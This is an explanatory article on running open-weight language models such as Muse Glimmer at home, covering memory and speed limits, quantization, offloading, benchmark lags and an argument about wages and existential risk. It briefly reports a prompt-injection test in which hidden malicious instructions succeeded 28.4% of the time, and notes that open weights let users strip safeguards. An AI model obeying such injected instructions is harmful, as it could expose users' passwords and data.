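# Open-weight AI models on consumer hardware: effects on work, access to compute and existential risk

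## The scenario and the argument it supports

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many are far too big to run at home, but smaller ones fit on consumer hardware, meaning the gaming graphics cards, laptops, desktops and phones sold to individuals. These smaller models have improved quickly since 2023. This improvement is the first premise of an argument that cheap AI at home would lead to falling wages, a shortage of physical resources and a danger to humanity.

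Suppose the owner of a small online shop has until now paid a freelance programmer to fix faults in the website. She has a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. In August 2026 Meta released a model called Muse Glimmer, whose smallest version is a single 16.8 GB file. She downloads this file, starts the model with one command, and gives it the website's code and a description of the fault. The model reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if something breaks. According to Meta's download page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model needs no network connection. On her card it writes about 75 tokens per second (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word), or about 233 with a small helper model that drafts text for the main model to check. She pays only for electricity and doesn't hire the freelancer for the job.

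The shopkeeper is imaginary, and test results are mixed on whether the model could really do the job. Meta reports that Muse Glimmer solved 76% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from public software projects, and 51.2% of a harder set. It scored 23.5% on a test of handling bank customers' requests. When testers hid malicious instructions in the material it was working through, 28.4% of the attacks succeeded, which is a serious concern if the model has access to a shop's passwords. All these figures are Meta's own. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* points out that the model is mostly ahead of Qwen3.6 27B, a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in Meta's tests but slightly behind it in an independent index. The model therefore seems able to do a good share of routine software repairs, but not to handle customers' money unsupervised.

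### Basic terms

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input into an output. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion of them. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Inference is running the finished model to get output. Both need compute, which means chips, their memory and the power to run them, but training needs far more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The shopkeeper pays only for inference, because one company pays for training once and everyone else can copy the finished weights.

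A model's weights have to fit in memory. *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer would normally need over 55 GB, which is more than gaming cards have. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits (about four in this case), which brings the model under 20 GB but reduces its quality somewhat. Meta measured an average loss of 1% across 15 benchmarks for the smallest file.

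"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source", though people often use the two as synonyms. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires much more than weights. Almost none of the well-known models meet it, according to O'Reilly, a technical publisher. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models at home, and found "purists" who insist on strict open-source standards alongside "pragmatists" who welcome any release they can use. The pragmatists' standard is the relevant one for the argument about work and danger, because the shopkeeper can put the freelancer out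 of work without seeing the training data.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so every model loses that status as better ones are released. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in 2002. Mass unemployment would not meet this definition, and neither would a war that killed millions, unless humanity never recovered.

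### Open, local and cheap

The shopkeeper's model is open (anyone can download the weights), local (it runs on a machine she owns) and cheap (each task costs her little). Models quite often have only one or two of these properties, which is easy to overlook because hers has all three.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights but can hardly be run on consumer hardware. Moonshot released the full weights for free download in July 2026 (Leung, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than ninety times as many as Muse Glimmer. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives that part as 104 billion. But the part changes from token to token, so the machine needs access to all the parameters. In its launch announcement,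 *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres.

Enthusiasts have run K3 at home anyway. MindStudio, a software vendor, describes four linked Mac Studio desktops, with 512 GB of memory each, on which K3 wrote about 14.7 tokens per second. That speed is usable, but the hardware is expensive. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) describes a cluster that cost about $40,000 and ran an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion parameters. Smaller machines can leave most of the weights on disk and fetch them as needed. A developer who did this with K3 on a laptop wrote on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, that each token requires reading roughly 17 GB. Willison (2026) relayed a report of a 397-billion-parameter model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second,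 a rate at which a 500-token answer takes almost fourteen minutes. A report that someone has run a giant model on a phone or laptop is therefore weak evidence that the model is fast enough for everyday work there.

Gemini Nano is the reverse case, a local but closed model. Google supplies it as part of a phone's software, in versions with 1.8 billion to roughly 4 billion parameters, according to Oberoi. It runs on the phone and costs next to nothing per task, but the owner has no authorised way to copy the weights to another machine, retrain them or remove the model's refusals.

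People can also rent open models. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million tokens of new input to K3 and $15 per million tokens of output. A 10,000-word document is roughly 13,000 tokens, so generating it costs about 20 cents, plus the charge for any reasoning the model does first. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains how to run Muse Glimmer, a model designed for home use, either on one's own computer or on a server rented by the hour. A local model is cheap only for someone who uses it enough to recoup the price of the computer.

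Each of these properties supports a different part of the argument. The effect on wages depends on the price of using a model. A freelancer faces the same competition from a closed model rented for a few cents per task as from one running on the shopkeeper's desk. Openness matters most for danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the reasons: nobody can recall weights after release, users can remove the safeguards more easily than on closed models, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. When a model runs locally, no company sees the requests, which adds privacy but also removes a chance to notice misuse. People often use evidence about one property to support a claim about another, for example by citing the low price of a rented model as proof of what is possible at home.

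### The five premises

No single author appears to have set out the whole argument. Its parts come from engineers, economists and people who study catastrophic risk, and put together they run as follows:

1. Capable models will run on consumer hardware.
2. Running them will cost less than human labour.
3. Individuals everywhere will be able to do it.
4. Physical inputs, such as energy, materials, land and machines, will then limit output.
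5. This combination could cause an existential catastrophe.

Anyone with a suitable graphics card can test whether capable models run on consumer hardware by downloading Muse Glimmer. In spring 2026, O'Reilly already judged local models good enough for uses that until recently had required a frontier model. But whether a model is capable depends on the task, since the same model can repair most of a set of software faults and fail most of a set of banking tasks.

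The claim about cost starts from two observable figures: what a task costs in electricity and hardware, and what a person charges for it. The step from there to lower pay is economic theory, and it depends on what else people can do with their time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others argue that widespread automation could cut employment and wages considerably.

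Access is also an empirical question, which depends on the price of hardware and the supply of chips, electricity and skill. O'Reilly describes developers in Uganda and Malaysia who have adapted Chinese open-weight models to local languages, which gives the premise some support. But members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied complained of a steep learning curve, even though they were keen enough to join a forum on the subject.

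The claim that physical inputs will limit output rests almost entirely on theory. When one input to production becomes abundant, whichever other input is still scarce should limit output, and the owners of that scarce input should collect most of the income. This reasoning is standard, but no economy has yet had AI labour cheap enough to test it. It also doesn't establish which input would be scarce. If some tasks remain that only people can do, the scarce input might be human labour.

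The last premise is a forecast about how people, states and AI systems would behave in conditions nobody has seen. Measurements, such as tests of whether a model helps with a dangerous task, can inform this forecast but can't settle it.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Models might run well at home but still need so much human checking that they save little. They might be cheap to run in rich countries but unaffordable elsewhere. The first four premises could all prove true and leave the world very unequal and short of copper and electricity, but in no danger of extinction. The risk of catastrophe also depends less on the earlier premises than the numbering suggests. A group that wants to build a weapon with an open-weight model doesn't need low wages or scarce materials. It needs little beyond a sufficiently capable model and someone able to run it, so this route to catastrophe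 would remain even if the economic premises were wrong.

### How models came to run at home

Computing has moved from institutions to individuals before. Until the mid-1970s, companies, universities and governments owned most computers. People submitted jobs to a mainframe or shared it through terminals, and the institution decided who got time on it. The Altair 8800 of 1975, the Apple II of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981 gave individuals computers of their own. But large computers remained in use, and much of what people do on their phones today relies on data centres. The precedent therefore supports the spread of small machines but does not show that they replace large ones.

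The equivalent moment for language models came in early 2023. In February, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly online. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook. The shopkeeper's one command starts a later version of the same program. Lee and colleagues credit the first LLaMA with making local inference popular. They collected more than 730,000 comments that members of r/LocalLLaMA wrote between March 2023 and January 2025. Members wanted privacy, reliability, room to experiment and freedom from the content rules of commercial services, but they conceded that closed models often performed better.

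In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. R1's results were evidence that open-weight models could come close to the frontier, but the full version had 671 billion parameters and, like K3, was too large for a laptop. DeepSeek also published smaller versions, down to 1.5 billion parameters. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019.

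The open-weight models released in 2026 included several small enough for a good laptop or a gaming card, as well as K3, the largest yet. Among the small ones, Google's Gemma 4 appeared in the spring in sizes from 2 billion to 31 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B came soon after, and Meta's Muse Glimmer followed in August. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that K3 is roughly four to five months behind the American frontier. The developers of the smaller models do not claim to be that close, and Meta rates Muse Glimmer as generally less capable than Muse Spark, the larger model it was derived from.

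## Which models fit on a personal computer, and how fast they run

How well a model runs on a home computer depends mostly on the computer's memory. The memory has to be big enough to hold the model, and the chip has to read the model from memory fast enough to write text at a useful speed. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both limits. Engineers have found several ways to ease them, but each one lowers quality, reduces speed or uses more memory.

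### The memory budget

A graphics card has its own memory, called VRAM, which its chip can read much faster than the computer's ordinary memory (RAM). A model runs at full speed only if it fits in VRAM together with its working data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adds up the requirement like this:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per parameter, a typical figure for 4-bit models. The 4-bit codes take up 0.5 bytes, and most of the remaining 0.04 bytes is for scale factors, which turn the codes back into usable numbers.

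The KV cache (key-value cache) is a store of the model's work on earlier text. For every token, each layer of the network computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. Recomputing them for the whole text at every step would be very slow, so the software keeps them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the cache's size:

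cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the software stores both a key and a value. A head is one of several units in a layer that work in parallel to draw information from earlier text. The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the prompt and the model's output so far.

Overhead is memory that the graphics driver and other software use or waste. Epoch AI allows about 2 GiB for it. (A gibibyte, or GiB, is about 7% more than a gigabyte.)

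By this calculation, the 24 GB RTX 4090 has about 22.4 GiB of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.6 GiB for weights, 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead. The total is 22.2 GiB, which barely fits. The shopkeeper's 32 GB RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB and can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.

But 8,000 tokens isn't much for a reasoning model, which writes long intermediate working before it answers and stores all of it in the cache. Epoch AI notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache from about 6.6 to 15 GiB. The same formula would then leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on the 24 GB card and about 25 billion on the 32 GB card.

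Some newer models can exceed these lower ceilings because their designers have shrunk the cache. In Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face, 16 heads share each stored key and value. Three out of every four layers also look back only 2,048 tokens, so they store no more than that many. Putting Meta's published layer and head counts into the cache formula gives about 0.35 GB for 20,000 tokens, less than a fortieth of Epoch AI's figure. With that cache, the 32 GB card could hold about 55 billion parameters. The largest model that fits on the card during a long piece of reasoning therefore has somewhere between 25 and 55 billion parameters, depending on its design.

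Muse Glimmer fits comfortably. Meta estimates that the smallest build takes about 20 GB, including its image reader and the small drafting model. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, from the documentation of vLLM, a program for running models, lists a 4-bit version that runs on one RTX 5090 with the full context of 131,072 tokens. The owner still has to leave enough room for the context, because Meta warns that if the model runs out while it is reasoning, it gives no answer and the software reports no error.

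### The speed limit

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight that the model uses. It does very little with each one. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) works out the balance for an ordinary desktop processor, which can do about a trillion calculations per second but reads only about 50 GB per second from RAM. To stay busy, it would need to do 20 calculations on every byte. Writing text with a 4-bit model needs about four. So the processor spends most of its time waiting for data, and the speed of reading sets the limit:

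tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The same holds for graphics cards, whose memory is far faster but whose chips can also calculate far more. The RTX 5090 reads 1.79 TB per second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so for one with 27 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, the card must read 14.6 GB per token. This sets a ceiling of 1,790 ÷ 14.6, or about 123 tokens per second. For a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, the card reads only about 1.6 GB per token, and the ceiling is about 1,100 tokens per second.

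Meta ran the same 16.8 GB build of Muse Glimmer on three machines without the drafting model, so its measurements are a good check on the formula. The laptop bandwidths come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face.

| Machine | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured by Meta (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 graphics card | 1,790 | 107 | 74.9 | 70% |
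| MacBook with M5 Max chip | 614 | 37 | 26.6 | 73% |
| MacBook with M4 Max chip | 546 | 33 | 23.7 | 73% |

All three machines reach nearly the same share of their ceilings, even though their bandwidths differ by a factor of more than three. This is strong evidence that memory bandwidth limits the speed of a dense model of this size. The formula predicts the speed of small or sparse models less well. *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) reports 214 tokens per second for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. That is very fast, but only about a fifth of the ceiling.

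Part of the gap comes from work that takes the same time however fast the memory is. For every token, the computer's main processor must start a long series of small programs on the graphics chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured the effect on data-centre cards running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%, a shortfall the paper attributes to these start-up delays. Something similar probably happens with the 3-billion-active model on the RTX 5090. At 214 tokens per second, each token takes 4.7 milliseconds, but reading the weights should take only 0.9 milliseconds of that. Faster memory would therefore help this model much less than it would help Muse Glimmer.

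The cache also slows the model down, because the chip has to read it again for every token. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) found that in Qwen3-8B, a small dense model, the cache's share of all reading rose from 0.5% at 512 tokens to 24.2% at about 32,000. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that recent MacBooks lose 30 to 50% of their speed once the text passes about 10,000 tokens. Some slow results are mistakes. The person who measured 214 tokens per second at first got only 18 on the successor model, because of a fault in the set-up.

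These differences in speed can add minutes to a reasoning model's response. Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* measured an average of 52.1 tokens per second for a 5-bit version of that dense model on an RTX 5090. At that rate, 20,000 tokens take more than six minutes, compared with about a minute and a half at 214 tokens per second.

A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes, because the chip can process many prompt tokens in each pass through the weights. Serving many users at once is efficient for a similar reason, since one pass can produce a token for each of them. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports up to 236 tokens per second for a single user on an RTX 5090, and up to 1,452 in total across simultaneous requests. These figures come from the developers of the serving software and include the drafting model. The shopkeeper reaches the higher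 speed only if she runs many jobs at once. A company with thousands of customers always does, so data centres have a lower cost per token. This advantage is limited because each request needs its own cache, as *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) points out.

### Stretching the limits

Quantization saves memory and also raises the maximum speed, because the chip can read smaller weights faster. The loss of accuracy depends on how far the compression goes. Meta measured a loss of 0.2% for its larger, 19.7 GB build of Muse Glimmer, against 1% for the shopkeeper's file. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a dense 4-bit model typically loses one to three points on a widely used index of capability. The index tests full-precision versions, so a published score can be slightly higher than what a laptop owner gets.

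Versions of a model with the same number of bits per weight can differ in quality. The developers of Colibrì, a free program for running very large models, warn against using older 4-bit conversions of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These conversions scored about nine points worse on quality than the recommended 4-bit version and sometimes caused the model to get stuck in loops. The versions differed mainly in how they grouped the weights that share a scale factor.

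Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, as Meta did when it made Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. Unlike quantization, which compresses a finished model, distillation produces a new model with fewer parameters, so it needs less memory and the computer reads less data per token. Someone has to build the large model first, and the small one is usually less capable. Home users benefit only when a company trains and publishes the smaller model.

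A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. This makes the model fast for its size, but the idle experts still take up memory. *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* reports that, on the same 16 GB card, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters ran at about 98 tokens per second and a dense model with 27 billion ran at 31. According to Epoch AI, a mixture-of-experts model does better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters but worse than a dense model with the same total. The design therefore suits machines with plenty of fairly slow memory, like a MacBook, better than a gaming card with a small amount of very fast memory.

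Speculative decoding produces more than one token per pass through the weights. A small drafting model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeps the correct ones and replaces the first wrong one. The quality of the text stays the same because the main model checks every drafted token. Muse Glimmer's drafter proposes blocks of 16 tokens and takes up 1.6 GB. Meta measured 233 tokens per second with it on the RTX 5090, about twice the ceiling in the table, which the formula calculates for one token per pass.

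The speedup from the drafter varies a lot. Meta's speedup was 3.1 times on the RTX 5090 but only 1.5 times on the M4 Max. If the main model rejects most of the proposals, the extra work can take more time than it saves. In the test on the 16 GB card, speculative decoding made the mixture-of-experts model 1.47 times faster and the dense model 42% slower. Hessling planned to use it with Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 5090 but couldn't get any version to work, so he used ordinary decoding instead.

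The last technique, offloading, keeps some of the weights outside VRAM, in RAM or on disk. If the weights are read from RAM at 50 GB per second, a dense model with 27 billion parameters that sits entirely in RAM can generate at most 3.4 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters could reach about 31, so offloading is much more practical for models of this type. Many programs keep the weights that every token needs on the graphics card and leave the rest in RAM. Colibrì's developers report that this method generates about 50 tokens per second with a 68 GB version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a desktop with a 24 GB workstation card and 62 GB of RAM.

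Disks are slower still. *LazyWeights* (2026) calculates the time per token as the usual time plus the time spent fetching data from storage, which is the number of bytes fetched divided by the storage's speed. Once a model no longer fits in memory, fetching takes up most of the total. Caching helps because some experts are used repeatedly, and the software can keep those in memory.

*Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Dan Woods used a method from a 2023 Apple paper to run a model with 397 billion parameters on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. The compressed model took up 120 GB on disk and generated more than 5.5 tokens per second. The same method can run smaller models on cheaper machines. *Open-source engine running Gemma 4 26B in 2 GB RAM* reports 5 to 6 tokens per second on a MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory, and 31 to 35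 on a newer MacBook Pro. Five tokens per second is enough for a short answer, but 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than an hour.

### Large models on small machines in 2026

Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer with only quantization, and a drafter can make it faster. Developers have also tried to run much larger models at home, with very different results.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter it would need over 150 GB of memory, more than any MacBook has. Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of the Redis database, reduced it to 80.8 GB by storing the experts, which make up most of the model, at about 2 bits and keeping the parts that every token uses at 8 bits. This version fits on a MacBook with 128 GB. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists it among the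 models that comfortably generate at least 5 tokens per second on that machine when working with a text of moderate length.

Sanfilippo calls it the first local model he has used for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT. This is one expert's impression of his own system, but he has experimented with local models since they first appeared. The documentation for DwarfStar's *ds4*, his program for running the model, recommends 96 or 128 GB of memory and describes the software as beta quality. The speed drops sharply with less memory. Colibrì's developers list 0.93 tokens per second for a larger, 167 GB version of the same model on a desktop with 32 GB of RAM, without using a graphics card.

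Edge0 (2026) designed Edge0-145B, released in November, for personal computers from the start instead of compressing a model made for data centres. Groups of 64 experts share two large matrices, and each expert adds only a small set of its own parameters. The model has 145 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at each step. Edge0 reports that the model uses at most 29 GB of memory and runs at over 80 tokens per second on a laptop such as a MacBook Pro. The company also reports that a smaller model with 35 billion parameters runs at 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, using about 2.5 GB of memory.

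All these figures come from Edge0's own testing, and its description of the memory is hard to follow. It also says that about 40 GB of experts sit in system memory and another 48 GB of vocabulary data on the disk. Since 40 GB can't fit into 29 GB, the 29 GB figure may leave out part of the memory or refer to a different set-up, so it's unclear whether a laptop with 32 GB is enough. The reported speed is at least physically possible. If the active parameters took 0.54 bytes each, the memory bandwidth of an M5 Max would allow about 114 tokens per second, and Edge0 also uses speculative decoding. But the model could get near that speed only if it rarely had to wait for the disk.

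The most extreme case is Colibrì, a program whose developer wanted to run GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, on a laptop with 25 GB of RAM. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it worked, at 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second. The 1.5 TB in the title is the model's size at full precision. Colibrì runs a 4-bit copy, with 9.9 GB in RAM and about 370 GB of experts on disk, according to the developer's post, *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer*.

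The drive's read speed explains the model's speed almost exactly. About 11 GB of experts change from one token to the next, and the laptop's drive reads roughly 1 GB per second, so each token should take around 11 seconds. A 500-token answer would take between about an hour and a half and three hours, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take two to five days. A user could leave a single hard question running overnight, but couldn't hold a conversation or have the model repair a website by trial and error.

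More memory helps, but the model is still slow. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* tested it on a workstation with 128 GB of memory and a drive that reads about 3 GB per second. The results were consistent with 0.5 to 1 token per second, and the disk was still the bottleneck. Colibrì's developers list 1.83 tokens per second on a similar machine after the program had loaded the experts it uses most. Their best result is about 9 tokens per second, on a machine with six RTX 5090s that didn't need to read from disk. The six cards have 192 GB of VRAM in total, about half of what the experts need, so the rest presumably sat in slower RAM.

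In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) says that running GLM-5.2 properly takes a server with eight workstation cards or a very powerful desktop, but he predicts that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 will run a newer model that is just as capable with far fewer parameters. He points out that his RTX 3090, a card from 2020 that once ran Llama 2, now runs Qwen3.6-27B. Osman's company helps customers run models on their own hardware, so he has an interest in the prediction coming true.

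## How far local models lag behind the best ones

A model can run quickly at home and still be much worse than the best one available. Researchers often express this difference as a capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and another class of models matching it. If the best local model in July does as well on a test as the best model in the world did the previous December, the lag is seven months.

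Published estimates cover two lags. The open-closed lag compares the best open-weight models of any size with the best closed models. The one-card lag compares models that fit on a single gaming card with the frontier, and it is normally longer because the strongest open-weight models need a server. The one-card lag is the relevant one for the shopkeeper's PC, but most of the recent research is about the open-closed lag.

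### Measuring the lag

Researchers start with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. They plot the best score in each class of models against the release date and fit a trend line to each class. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in score, and the horizontal distance is the lag:

lag at a given score = date the local trend reaches it − date the frontier trend reaches it

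When both lines are equally steep, this simplifies to:

lag = gap in score ÷ points gained per year

A gap of 8 points is a lag of six months if local models and the best models both gain 16 points a year, and a year if they gain 8. So the lag can shrink because both are improving faster, even though local models are as many points behind as before.

### One gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on a single consumer graphics card lag behind the best models. It considered models that fit in the memory of an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 at 4 bits per parameter. It fitted trend lines to each group's top scores on four measures and averaged the time gap between the lines.

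| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% about seven months earlier, in December 2024.

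The lag is longest on LM Arena, where people write their own prompts and vote for the answer they prefer. One possible reason is that developers can't tune a model to a fixed list of questions there. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the scores suggest. But Epoch AI also left out models that run only with offloading or extreme quantization, and including them would probably shorten the lag a little.

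This estimate predates Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and Muse Glimmer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, contains no newer estimate of the same kind, but scores that Epoch published in May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that fits on one card at 4 bits, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. The margins of error overlap and this is only one model, so the comparison doesn't establish that the lag for models that fit on one card has grown, but it suggests that the lag hadn't shrunk to a few months.

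### Open models of any size

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since the start of 2026. That is well inside the earlier interval, so the two figures are weak evidence that the lag was growing.

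The four-month figure also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treated an open model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed model scored higher by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Closed models had passed that score five months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. But K2.6's margin of error is wide enough that it might also tie with later closed models, and counting ties shortens the lag.

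The most recent estimate of the lag in cybersecurity is longer. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, the successor to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A few months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven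 months before it. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks.

AISI also cautions that the narrower lag can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then jointly tested the much larger Kimi K3, which, according to Aspen Digital, did better than GLM-5.2 but still significantly worse than the newest frontier models. These estimates concern open models of any size, and GLM-5.2 and K3 are far too big for a gaming card, so a model on the shopkeeper's PC probably lags further behind at cyber tasks.

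### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis posted on an online forum, used nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds and measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025. For recent models, the lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

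The likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, or don't fully remove the test questions from the training data. Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low for this reason. But the private figure may be too high. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and this can introduce faults that lower the scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

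The lag on a single private benchmark can be much longer than the average. An earlier forum post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, looked only at WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open model had matched its score on WeirdML, even though R1 had matched the full o1 on several better-known benchmarks.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which a closed lab makes an advance and pulls ahead, and other developers then work out what it did and copy it. The gap is therefore wide just after an advance and narrow just before the next one. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start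 of the current period of AI agents. A model that matches another's benchmark scores may still be less useful. Kimi K3 scored above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

Despite the shorter catch-up times, Dborin (2026) found in June 2026 that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The article's title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, gives the date on which the lag would reach zero if the trend on one widely used index continued. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi's lag of three months is about the same as Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025.

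### What share of questions local models can answer

The shopkeeper can't tell from a lag in months how many of her requests a local model could handle. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 local models on about a million queries. Half were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the others were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. To succeed on a reasoning question, a model's answer had to agree with a reference answer. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared the local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and a win or a tie counted as a success.

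The best single local model succeeded on 23.2% of the queries in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The paper also gives a higher figure of 88.7%, but this assumes that each query goes to whichever of the 20-odd models handles it best, which a home user would have to know in advance.

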